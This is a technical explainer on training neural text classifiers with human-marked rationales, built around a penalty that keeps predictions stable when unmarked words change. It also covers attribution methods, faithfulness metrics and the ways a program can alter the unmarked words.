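# Training text classifiers to ignore words that people mark as unimportant

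## Text classifiers, human-marked evidence and explanations

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless comments. Developers build one by running a learning algorithm on many texts already labelled with the correct category. The labels don't explain why a text belongs in its category, so a classifier can learn to give right answers for poor reasons.

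In a standard collection of film reviews, one sentence labelled positive contains the words "smoothly under the direction of spielberg". A person looking for the praise would point to "smoothly". Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on this collection and found that "spielberg" also had a large positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name predicts the label because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, but it isn't evidence that this reviewer liked this film. Similarly, "seagal" (the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal) had a larger negative weight than "failure".

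One remedy is to have people mark the words that justify each label, then penalise the classifier during training whenever changes to other words shift its prediction. How this penalty works, and how to check that it has worked, depend on how the classifier gets from the words to a label.

### From words to probabilities

A neural text classifier first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It then looks up every token in a table that holds one vector (a list of several hundred numbers) per vocabulary entry. That vector is the token's embedding. The layers of the network repeatedly mix these vectors, so that the vector for "smoothly" comes to reflect the words around it. Finally the network condenses everything into a single vector and computes from it one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

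$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 2 for positive and 0 for negative, the review gets a 0.88 probability of being positive and a 0.12 probability of being negative.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives a review a 0.88 probability of being positive, the loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$ when the review is positive and $-\ln 0.12 \approx 2.1$ when it is negative. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many batches of text.

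This loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. A classifier that gets its 0.88 from "smoothly" and another that gets it from "spielberg" have the same loss on the sentence, so training does not favor the better one. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, described this as a credit assignment problem. Many features of a text could account for its label, and an algorithm needs a lot of data to identify the ones that do.

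### Marked words, shortcuts and new data

People can supply some of the missing information directly by marking the words that they think justify a text's label. These marked words form a rationale, which some papers call the importance set, and the rest of the text is unmarked. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators to highlight "words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it if the review was negative, and showed them examples such as "the romance was enchanting".

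A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. "Spielberg" is one, and a careful annotator would leave it unmarked. But not every unmarked word is a shortcut. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, noticed that "still" and the question mark help to classify film reviews, although hardly anyone would list them as signs of opinion. Sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing" and "What was the director thinking?" show why they help. Zaidan and colleagues also found that a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. Unmarked text contains both useful information and shortcuts, which is a persistent problem for any method that treats it as irrelevant.

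Shortcuts are easy to miss because they do no harm on ordinary test data. Researchers usually take the test data from the same collection as the training data, so Spielberg's films get good reviews in both. Shortcuts cause errors on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or domain than the training data, and on reviews of a bad Spielberg film. A film-review classifier in *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) relied heavily on words specific to its training set, such as actors' names, so it judged sentiment poorly in other kinds of text.

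Average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some groups, even within one dataset. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, to detect toxic comments. Its overall accuracy was about 92.6%. They divided the comments into sixteen groups, according to whether the comment was toxic and which of eight demographic identities it mentioned. The lowest accuracy in any group, called the worst-group accuracy, was 59.0%.

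A correlation in the data does not show how far modern networks use such shortcuts, so Ravuru and Srivastava tested the models themselves. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove a suspicious pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns, including word overlap between the sentences (as a sign that one follows from the other) and negation (as a sign of contradiction). RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, used six. One pattern with a very strong statistical link to contradiction had no reliable effect on either model. They found no exploited shortcuts on film reviews, but the candidates there were sentiment words, which are proper evidence, so the result does not show whether BERT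 relies on something like a director's name.

### Four ways to score words

Wang and Culotta's word-counting classifier has a list of word weights, so anyone can look up the weight of "spielberg". A deep network has no such list, so researchers use attribution techniques, which score how much each token contributed to a prediction. Four of these techniques are common in work on human-marked evidence.

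Attention mixes information across tokens. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one and builds the new vector as a weighted average over the tokens, so the weights look like importance scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, suggested that the weights can mislead because the vectors being averaged already contain information from their neighbours, so a high weight at the position of "smoothly" may reflect "spielberg". Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that they predict importance only noisily. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores and often found little correlation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such findings do not rule attention out as an explanation, and proposed tests for when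 it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this dispute concerned small recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism.

A gradient gives the rate at which the classifier's output would change if a number in a token's embedding changed slightly. Multiplying each number by its rate and adding up the products gives one score per token, and a single backward pass through the network yields the scores for the whole text. However, gradients describe only small changes. When the classifier is very confident, the probability curve is nearly flat, so even a decisive word can get a score close to zero.

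Leave-one-out is cruder and easier to understand. It deletes one token, runs the classifier again, and measures how far the probability falls. This can miss important words when the text contains others that provide the same evidence. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and the probability of a negative label is 0.9 with either word or both, but 0.5 with neither. Deleting only one leaves the probability at 0.9, so both words score zero.

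SHAP deals with this case by trying every combination. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. The score of token $i$ is a weighted average of the difference it makes when it joins each possible subset $S$ of the other tokens:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

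Here $F$ is the set of all tokens and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. With two tokens, both weights are one half, and "dull" scores $\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.9)=0.2$. "Boring" scores the same, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.4. The number of subsets doubles with every extra token, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. It also needs a convention for representing absent words, because the network is built to take complete text as input.

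### Plausible and faithful explanations

These techniques can disagree about the same prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against trusting whichever one picks the most sensible words. They distinguished an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction.

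Suppose a classifier labels the Spielberg sentence positive only because of the name. An explanation that highlights "smoothly" is plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights "spielberg" looks foolish, but it is faithful and far more useful to anyone trying to find out what is wrong with the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case where the stakes are high. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning.

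Agreement with a human rationale, however close, shows that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful, because the rationale records what people think should matter. This distinction matters even more when the marks are used in training. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) showed in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that a classifier can learn to produce human-looking attention scores while its predictions still depend on other words.

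### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Faithfulness needs a test that leaves human opinion out, and the common ones work by deletion. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ on the text $x$, $r$ for a chosen set of words from the text, and $x\setminus r$ for what remains without them. DeYoung and colleagues defined

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

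where $j$ is the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when only the chosen words are left, and comprehensiveness is the drop when they are gone. The names invite a mistake: *low* sufficiency is good, since a value near zero means that the chosen words are enough by themselves, whereas comprehensiveness should be high.

Suppose the shortcut classifier gives the full sentence a 0.90 probability of being positive. If $r$ is "smoothly", suppose the probability is 0.55 for the word alone and 0.88 for the sentence without it. Sufficiency is then $0.90-0.55=0.35$ and comprehensiveness is $0.90-0.88=0.02$. Both scores are bad because the classifier hardly uses the word. If $r$ is "spielberg", suppose the two probabilities are 0.87 and 0.52. Sufficiency falls to 0.03 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.38, which shows that the classifier relies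 on "spielberg" as a shortcut.

If the set $r$ holds the words that an attribution technique scores highest, the measures test that technique. If $r$ is the human rationale, they test whether the classifier depends on the words that people marked, which is what a training penalty is meant to achieve.

DeYoung and colleagues ran the first kind of test on a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Besides attention and gradients, they used LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. They averaged each measure over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens.

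| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human marks (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched the human marks best and LIME matched them barely better than chance, but removing the words that LIME picked hurt the classifier most. All the rows describe the same classifier, so these differences come from the explanations. The pattern did not hold on a fact-checking dataset in the same benchmark, where LIME came first on all three measures.

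Deletion tests can mislead because a review cut down to a few highlighted words is often ungrammatical and unlike the training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the odd input more than the missing evidence. Confidence can even rise, as in an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) where the words "the greatest family-oriented" get a higher positive probability than the full sentence they come from, which makes sufficiency negative. The paper concludes that sufficiency largely measures how much the surrounding text shifts the prediction in either direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) recommends treating both measures as specific diagnostic tests and reading them alongside other properties of an explanation. That advice seems right, and it applies equally when the measures are used to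 judge a training method.

### Where the idea came from

Training on human-marked evidence goes back to Zaidan and colleagues, who also introduced the term "annotator rationales". One of them highlighted an average of between eight and nine passages in each of 1,800 film reviews. The team then trained a linear classifier to be less confident about a review with a marked passage removed (a "contrast example") than about the full review, and accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

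Ten years later, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, took the opposite approach with neural networks, using annotations of the features that should *not* matter. Their training loss combined cross-entropy with a penalty on the gradient at those features. Because human annotations can be imprecise, they kept the marked features in the input and only softly discouraged their use. They also considered a more direct method, changing the irrelevant features and checking whether the prediction moved, but decided against it because someone would first have to define a sensible change for each domain. This is difficult for text, where it is far from obvious what should replace a word like "spielberg".

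## The penalty for changing a prediction when unmarked words change

The direct method that Ross and colleagues set aside takes only one line to write down. Let $x$ be a training text with the correct label $y$, and let $p(x)$ be the probabilities that the classifier computes for it. Make a copy $x'$ in which every marked word stays as it is and some of the unmarked words change. The training objective for this text is

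$$L=\ell\bigl(p(x),y\bigr)+\alpha\,D\bigl(p(x),p(x')\bigr)$$

The first term is the task loss, here the usual cross-entropy. The second is the insensitivity penalty, where $D$ measures the distance between the two predictions and the developer chooses the weight $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary training. A larger $\alpha$ penalizes the classifier more for changing its prediction when only unmarked words have changed.

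A mask $m$ records which words may change, with 1 for each unmarked token and 0 for each marked one. If the change is random noise $\varepsilon$ added to the embeddings $x$, the changed embeddings are $x'=x+m\odot\varepsilon$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so marked words get no noise. If the program replaces words instead, it replaces only those where the mask is 1. The mask is not an input to the classifier, so people need to mark only the training texts.

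### One training step

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of texts with their labels and masks.
2. Copy each text and change some of the words where the mask is 1.
3. Run the originals and the copies through the same network, with the same parameters.
4. Compute the task loss from the predictions on the originals.
5. Compute the distance between each original's prediction and its copy's, multiply by $\alpha$, and add the result to the task loss.
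6. Adjust the parameters to lower this total, as in ordinary training.

In principle, the penalty is an average over every possible change to the unmarked words, but there are far too many to try. One randomly changed copy of each text is usually enough, because each pass through the data uses a different copy. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) and *VisFIS* (2022), a study of systems that answer questions about images, both sampled one copy per text.

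The second set of predictions makes training slower. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) used nearly the same loss and needed twice the memory. On a standard set of small images, one pass through the data took about 75 seconds instead of 24. Part of that extra time went to calculating which features to change, a step that human marks make unnecessary.

### Comparing predictions, or training on the copy

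There are two common ways to turn the idea into a loss. The prediction-distance version is the objective above. $D$ can be the squared difference between the two probabilities, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

It is zero when the predictions are identical. Garg and colleagues instead took the absolute difference between the logits.

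The task-loss version never compares the predictions. It treats the copy as another training example with the same label as the original:

$$L=\ell\bigl(p(x),y\bigr)+\alpha\,\ell\bigl(p(x'),y\bigr)$$

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with this objective. They mostly used the most damaging change they could find within set limits, but one variant averaged over random noise.

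*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes an early form of this idea for text. The system shows a user a prediction and the words that LIME scores as important. If the label is right but some of those words are irrelevant, the user points them out. The system then makes several copies of the text in which it randomises or swaps the irrelevant words, gives the copies the same label and adds them to the training data. This works with any learning algorithm because only the data change, whereas the prediction-distance version needs access to the loss.

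The versions also differ when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it makes the same prediction on the original and the copy, giving the correct label a probability of only 0.2. The prediction-distance penalty is zero, while the task-loss version pushes both probabilities up. Low task loss on both texts does keep the predictions close. If both losses are below 0.1, both probabilities of the correct label are above $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$, so they can't differ by more than about 0.095. On texts where the classifier's loss stays high, the task-loss version allows much larger gaps.

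### A worked example

Consider the review "A dull film, seen on a Friday". An annotator has marked "dull" and nothing else. A linear sentiment model adds up word weights to get the negative logit, with the positive logit fixed at zero. "Dull" adds 1.5, "Friday" adds 0.8 because many bad films in the training data happened to come with that word, and the other words add nothing. The probability of a negative label is

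$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.5+0.8)}}=0.909$$

Replacing "Friday" with a neutral word leaves a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.818. The squared difference is $0.0913^2=0.0083$, and the KL divergence is

$$0.909\ln\frac{0.909}{0.818}+0.091\ln\frac{0.091}{0.182}=0.033$$

Whether a term shrinks a weight depends on the term's slope, which is how fast the term rises as the weight rises. Training moves weights against the slope, so a positive slope shrinks the weight and a negative one increases it.

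| Term | Value | Slope for "dull" | Slope for "Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss on the original | 0.096 | −0.091 | −0.091 |
| Squared difference | 0.0083 | −0.012 | +0.015 |
| KL divergence | 0.033 | −0.025 | +0.066 |
| Absolute logit difference | 0.8 | 0 | +1 |
| Task loss on the copy | 0.201 | −0.182 | 0 |

The task loss on the original increases both weights equally, which is the credit assignment problem that Zaidan and colleagues described. All three distances shrink the weight of "Friday". Unlike the logit difference, the squared difference and the KL divergence also increase the weight of "dull" a little, because a higher logit puts both predictions on a flatter part of the probability curve, where the extra 0.8 from "Friday" changes the probability less.

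The slopes also show that an $\alpha$ that works well with one distance may have almost no effect with another. The task loss on the original raises the weight of "Friday" at a rate of 0.091. On this text, the penalty outweighs that effect only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 6.0 for the squared difference, 1.4 for the KL divergence and 0.09 for the logit difference.

Task loss on the copy increases the weight of "dull" but doesn't directly change the weight of "Friday", since the copy doesn't contain that word. It still helps indirectly, because once "dull" accounts for the label, less task loss remains to increase the weight of "Friday". If the replacement words are random, "Friday" will also turn up in copies of positive reviews, where the task loss directly reduces its weight.

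An exact identity connects the two versions. Write $z$ and $z'$ for the negative logits of the original and the copy, and let $y$ be 1 if the correct label is negative and 0 if it is positive. Then

$$\ell\bigl(p(x'),y\bigr)=\ell\bigl(p(x),y\bigr)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+(p-y)(z'-z)$$

In the example, $0.201=0.096+0.033+0.073$, up to rounding. Training on the copy therefore includes the KL penalty plus a last term, which is positive when the change to unmarked words moves the prediction away from the correct label and negative when it moves the prediction closer. The task-loss version therefore penalizes helpful changes less than the KL penalty alone does.

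### The two versions on real text

Garg and colleagues compared both versions on a toxicity classifier trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without correction, the classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The words to ignore came from a fixed list of identity terms, not from marks on each comment. When a training comment contained one of 35 of these terms, the copy replaced it with another.

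They then measured how much the prediction changed, on average, when they swapped identity terms in short, harmless comments from another forum. The average change was 0.140 for the ordinary classifier and 0.127 for one trained on the copies with the task loss. The logit penalty reduced it to 0.071 with a weight of 0.05, and to 0.007 with a weight of 1. On artificial harmless sentences, training on the copies increased the change from 0.180 to 0.226. All the classifiers were about equally good at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones.

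This is good evidence that a prediction-distance penalty works on text for the words changed in training, but the effect doesn't carry over well to other words. For identity terms that Garg and colleagues kept out of the training swaps, the average change in prediction fell only from 0.091 to 0.084 with a penalty weight of 1. With a penalty weight of 5, the embeddings of the training terms became nearly interchangeable (their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, rose from 0.25 to 0.87). The classifier had learned to treat those words alike but had learned little about identity terms in general. Similarly, a penalty that shrinks the weight of "Friday" may not change the weight of "Tuesday" until "Tuesday" also appears unmarked in the training texts.

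The penalty can cause errors when the ignored words affect the correct label. In the same experiment, Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments containing identity terms that the ordinary classifier got right and the one trained with a penalty weight of 5 got wrong, compared with 20 where the reverse happened. One of the authors judged that in 27 of the 83, a different identity term could have changed the correct label, as when "gay" is used as an insult. Marking words separately in each text could in principle avoid this, because an annotator can mark a word in one comment and leave it unmarked in another.

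### Small noise and gradients

When the changes are small amounts of noise, the penalty turns into something simpler. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of one class, and add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every number in the embeddings of the unmarked tokens. For small noise, the change in the output is roughly the sum of each number's noise times its slope:

$$f(x+m\odot\varepsilon)-f(x)\approx\sum_i m_i\,\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

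Here $i$ runs over all the numbers in all the embeddings, and every number in a token's embedding has that token's mask value. Squaring the sum produces products $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, the product averages to zero because the noise is independent, and when they are the same it averages to $\sigma^2$. Only the squared terms survive:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x+m\odot\varepsilon)-f(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\approx\sigma^2\sum_i m_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2=\sigma^2\,\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f\rVert^2$$

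Suppose there are two unmarked numbers with slopes 0.3 and −0.4 and one marked number with slope 2, and we add noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to each unmarked number. The expected squared change in the prediction is $0.01\times(0.09+0.16)=0.0025$, which does not depend on the marked number's slope.

With small noise, the insensitivity penalty is approximately a gradient penalty with weight $\alpha\sigma^2$, similar to the one Ross and colleagues used. Halving $\sigma$ makes the penalty four times weaker unless $\alpha$ goes up to compensate. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with $\sigma^4$ and depend on how the gradient changes.

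Those terms matter when the changes are large. In the "Friday" example, the slope of the probability at a logit of 2.3 is 0.083, so the gradient estimate of the fall in probability from removing 0.8 from the logit is 0.066, while the actual fall is 0.091. The estimate is more than a quarter too low because the curve is flatter where the classifier is confident. Replacing a whole word can move an embedding much further than small noise does, so penalising real replacements differs in practice from penalising gradients, even though the two methods become equivalent as the changes shrink towards zero.

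In a linear model, zero-mean noise also makes the two versions of the objective equal on average. The noise moves the logit up as much as down, so the last term of the identity averages to zero. The average task loss on the noisy copies then equals the task loss on the original plus the average KL penalty, however large the noise. By contrast, replacing "Friday" with a neutral word always moves the logit down. In a deep network, even zero-mean noise can shift the average logit and make the two versions differ, although the difference is small when the classifier already confidently predicts the correct label.

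### What a zero penalty allows

A classifier that gives every text a 0.5 probability of being negative has zero penalty, because changing words never changes its prediction. Its task loss is $\ln 2\approx0.693$ per text. In the "Friday" example this is never the best option, since setting the weight of "Friday" to zero also removes the penalty and leaves a task loss of only 0.201. But when a text's useful evidence is unmarked, perhaps because the annotator stopped marking early, the classifier can remove the penalty only by ignoring that evidence, so a large $\alpha$ pushes its prediction towards 0.5. The task-loss version does not favour constant predictions, because the constant classifier also has a loss of 0.693 on the copy.

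The penalty also doesn't make the classifier use all the marked words. If an annotator marks both "dull" and "boring", both words appear in the original and in the copy, so a classifier that relies on "dull" alone can have a penalty of zero, just like one that uses both. The penalty discourages the classifier from using unmarked words, but how much it uses the marked ones depends on the task loss.

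Some related methods try to make the classifier depend on the marked words as well. *REFER* (2023) trains a second network to pick out rationales like those that people highlight, then adds two terms to the classifier's loss. With $r$ for the rationale alone, $x\setminus r$ for the text without it, and $\ell(\cdot)$ for the task loss on each input, they are

$$\max\bigl(-m_s,\;\ell(r)-\ell(x)\bigr)+m_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\bigl(-m_c,\;\ell(x)-\ell(x\setminus r)\bigr)+m_c$$

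where $m_s$ and $m_c$ are margins. The left-hand term grows when the rationale alone gives a worse prediction than the full text. It resembles an insensitivity penalty with every unmarked word deleted, except that it never penalises a prediction for improving by more than the margin. The right-hand term falls as removing the rationale makes the prediction worse, so a classifier that ignores the rationale pays for it. Even then, the classifier only has to depend on the rationale as a whole, and one marked word could do all the work.

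*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) instead trains the classifier to give the correct label a higher score on the human rationale than on random sets of tokens from the same text. This rewards the classifier for responding to the marked words, but it doesn't directly require the prediction on the full text to stay the same when unmarked words change.

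### Why explanations need not match the marks

A classifier with a penalty of zero may still have explanations that do not match the human marks, depending on how the attribution technique scores words.

An unmarked word's leave-one-out score is zero if the prediction never responds to changes that leave all the marked words in place, because deleting that word is one such change. This requires training to include changes to single words. Suppose "Friday" and "popcorn" are both unmarked, and "Friday" adds 0.8 to the negative logit while "popcorn" subtracts 0.8. If training always neutralises both words at once, the prediction stays the same and the penalty is zero, yet deleting either word alone still moves the logit by 0.8. Changing a different random subset of the unmarked words each time prevents this.

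SHAP scores need not go to zero, because SHAP also removes marked words. Take a review with only two words that matter, and suppose a deep network gives these probabilities of a negative label:

| Words present | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.5 |
| "Friday" only | 0.7 |
| "Dull" only | 0.9 |
| Both words | 0.9 |

As long as "dull" is present, "Friday" makes no difference, so the penalty is zero and so is the leave-one-out score of "Friday". Its SHAP score is

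$$\tfrac12(0.9-0.9)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.5)=0.1$$

"Dull" scores 0.3. A quarter of the total credit goes to "Friday", which the annotator left unmarked, even though training fully met its objective. A deep network can learn to use "Friday" as a fallback when it detects no clear opinion, but a linear model can't, because it gives the word the same weight whatever else is in the review.

The gap widens as more words are marked. A word's SHAP score is the average change in the prediction when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. The penalty fixes that change at zero only when all the marked words are already present. With $k$ marked words, an unmarked word comes after all of them in $1/(k+1)$ of the orders, so the penalty covers half of the SHAP score's weight when one word is marked and only a tenth when nine are.

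A fallback on "Friday" can affect real predictions whenever a new review expresses its opinion in words that the classifier doesn't recognise. In that case, SHAP would correctly give "Friday" some credit, while leave-one-out on the training reviews would not detect the problem.

### The closest experiments

No published study seems to have trained a text classifier with exactly this penalty, which combines a distance between predictions, changes to the unmarked words, and human marks on each text. Several studies come close, but each lacks one of these three parts.

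In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues used film reviews and sentence pairs in which people had marked words. They replaced growing shares of the unmarked words with random words from the vocabulary and trained classifiers on the altered texts. These texts replaced the originals, and the loss had no term that compared the two. *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (2022) also starts from rationales in text. It adds altered texts that keep their label ("semi-factual" examples) to very small training sets, which is a form of the task-loss version. Kamp and colleagues removed or masked the unmarked words to measure the effect on predictions, but the training method they studied works on token-level scores.

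Saliency guided training uses the right loss, the KL divergence between the predictions on the original and the altered text, and its experiments include film reviews. But it uses the classifier's own gradients, not people's marks, to choose which words to change. After this training, the words that gradients scored highest had more influence on film-review predictions (comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 and sufficiency fell from 0.042 to 0.013). On a fact-checking dataset the scores hardly changed. These results show that the training step is workable on text, but not whether the classifier relies on good evidence. A classifier with a high gradient on "spielberg" would keep that word and learn to ignore others.

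The closest match overall is in *VisFIS*, which used images. One of its experiments penalises the KL divergence between predictions on two versions of an image. Both contain the objects that matter for the question, but one also includes a random selection of the other objects. The program that generated the images also supplied the marks, so they were more exact than human marks would be.

| Source of the training signal | How often the prediction survives changes to unmarked objects | Agreement of explanations with the marks | Accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data |
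|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.9% | 28.8 | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| KL penalty using the marks | 93.1% | 14.3 | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Random objects hidden, no marks | 92.6% | 17.3 | 71.7% | 39.1% |

Agreement here is a rank correlation multiplied by 100. The penalty had its intended effect on the predictions, but the explanations agreed with the marks half as well as before. The attribution technique probably explains part of this. It scored each object by hiding all the others, so it tested every unmarked object with the marked ones missing, and the penalty doesn't constrain predictions in that case.

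*VisFIS* also tried training the system to be unsure when it was given only unmarked objects, which addresses the fallback problem directly. Average confidence on such inputs fell from 55.2% to 4.2%, but agreement with the marks dropped further, to 8.6. Removing the fallback in this way was evidently not enough to make the explanations match the marks.

In the last row of the table, hiding random objects during training, with the task loss and no marks, made the predictions almost as stable as the penalty did and gave better accuracy. This is probably because the ordinary system had never seen hidden objects, so training with any hidden objects would make its predictions more stable. Stability under changes to unmarked words is therefore weak evidence that the marks helped. An experiment on text would need the same control, with identical changes made to the same number of words, chosen at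 random instead of by the annotators.

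## Ways of changing the unmarked words

The penalty compares each training text with a copy in which some unmarked words have changed. Developers must choose what replaces those words, and the choice matters because a classifier learns to ignore only the kinds of changes that appear in training.

### Six changes to one sentence

Take the negative review "We saw this film on Friday and it was not great", and suppose an annotator has marked "not great". A program can change the rest in at least six ways:

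| Change | Altered copy | What the classifier learns to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | We saw this film on and it was not great | Whether "Friday" is there at all |
| Mask token | We saw this film on ▢ and it was not great | The difference between "Friday" and a blank |
| Synonym | We saw this movie on Friday and it was not great | The difference between "film" and "movie" |
| Language model's substitute | We saw this film on Netflix and it was not great | The difference between "Friday" and other words that fit there |
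| Noise on embeddings | The same words, with the vector for "Friday" moved slightly | Small shifts in that vector |
| Inserted text | We saw this film on Friday and it was not great. The popcorn was delicious. | Extra sentences about something else |

The mask token, shown here as ▢, is a special vocabulary entry that stands for a hidden word. During pre-training, BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict hidden words from context, so they can also generate substitutes.

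Deleting a word can produce a much larger penalty than replacing it. Suppose again that "Friday" adds 0.8 to the negative logit in a linear model. Deleting it changes the logit by 0.8, so the penalty reaches zero only if the weight of "Friday" does. Replacing it changes the logit by the difference between the two words' weights. If a language model suggests "Saturday", which adds 0.7, the logit changes by only 0.1, and the squared difference is 0.01 instead of 0.64. Training could remove even this small penalty by giving both words a weight of 0.75, but the classifier would still treat the day of the week as a sign of a bad film. Similarly, the embeddings of the identity terms that Garg and colleagues swapped became nearly interchangeable.

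Synonyms have this weakness most severely, because they tend to resemble the original word in every feature the classifier might use. A thesaurus also has no synonyms for "Spielberg". With inserted text, the penalty doesn't affect the weight of "Friday" in a linear model, because the word adds 0.8 to the score of both versions and cancels out. The penalty only shrinks the weights of the inserted words.

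These methods rely on the annotator having marked every word that determines the label. Suppose the annotator marked only "great" in the negative review "it was not great". Deletion can then produce "it was great", and a language model may well replace "not" with "really". Either change makes the correct label positive, but the training objective doesn't account for this. The task-loss version then trains the classifier to label "it was great" as negative, and the prediction-distance version trains it to ignore negation.

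Synonym replacement does less damage when "not" is unmarked, because few words can replace it, and adding a sentence at the end leaves the negation unchanged. The damage from noise is harder to notice because the text stays the same while the penalty makes the classifier less responsive to the vector for "not".

### Copies unlike any real text

Deletion and masking remove a word most thoroughly, but they also produce text unlike the classifier's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then replaces a word with the mask token to see how much it mattered. Every input becomes the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. The classifier's prediction for it can't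 come from the training data, so it depends largely on arbitrary things like the model's starting parameters and training settings.

The same problem can account for most of the penalty. In the review "A dull film, seen on a Friday", removing the influence of "Friday" lowered the probability of a negative label from 0.909 to 0.818, a squared difference of 0.0083. If the strange look of the copy lowers the probability further, to 0.6, the squared difference becomes 0.0955, which is more than eleven times as large and mostly unrelated to "Friday".

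Hase and colleagues measured how much different ways of removing tokens disturb a classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on short film reviews and on sentence pairs, using ten random seeds for each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens with every method, so differences in accuracy show how unfamiliar each kind of altered input is to the model. Replacing tokens with the mask token worked well, as did leaving them in place but stopping the rest of the network from attending to them. On the film reviews, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the attention method did, and replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

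Averaging the predictions over a language model's substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because those copies look the most natural. One possible reason is that the removed tokens included sentiment words, so a fluent substitute could supply false evidence. If so, the insensitivity penalty should be less affected, because it keeps the marked words.

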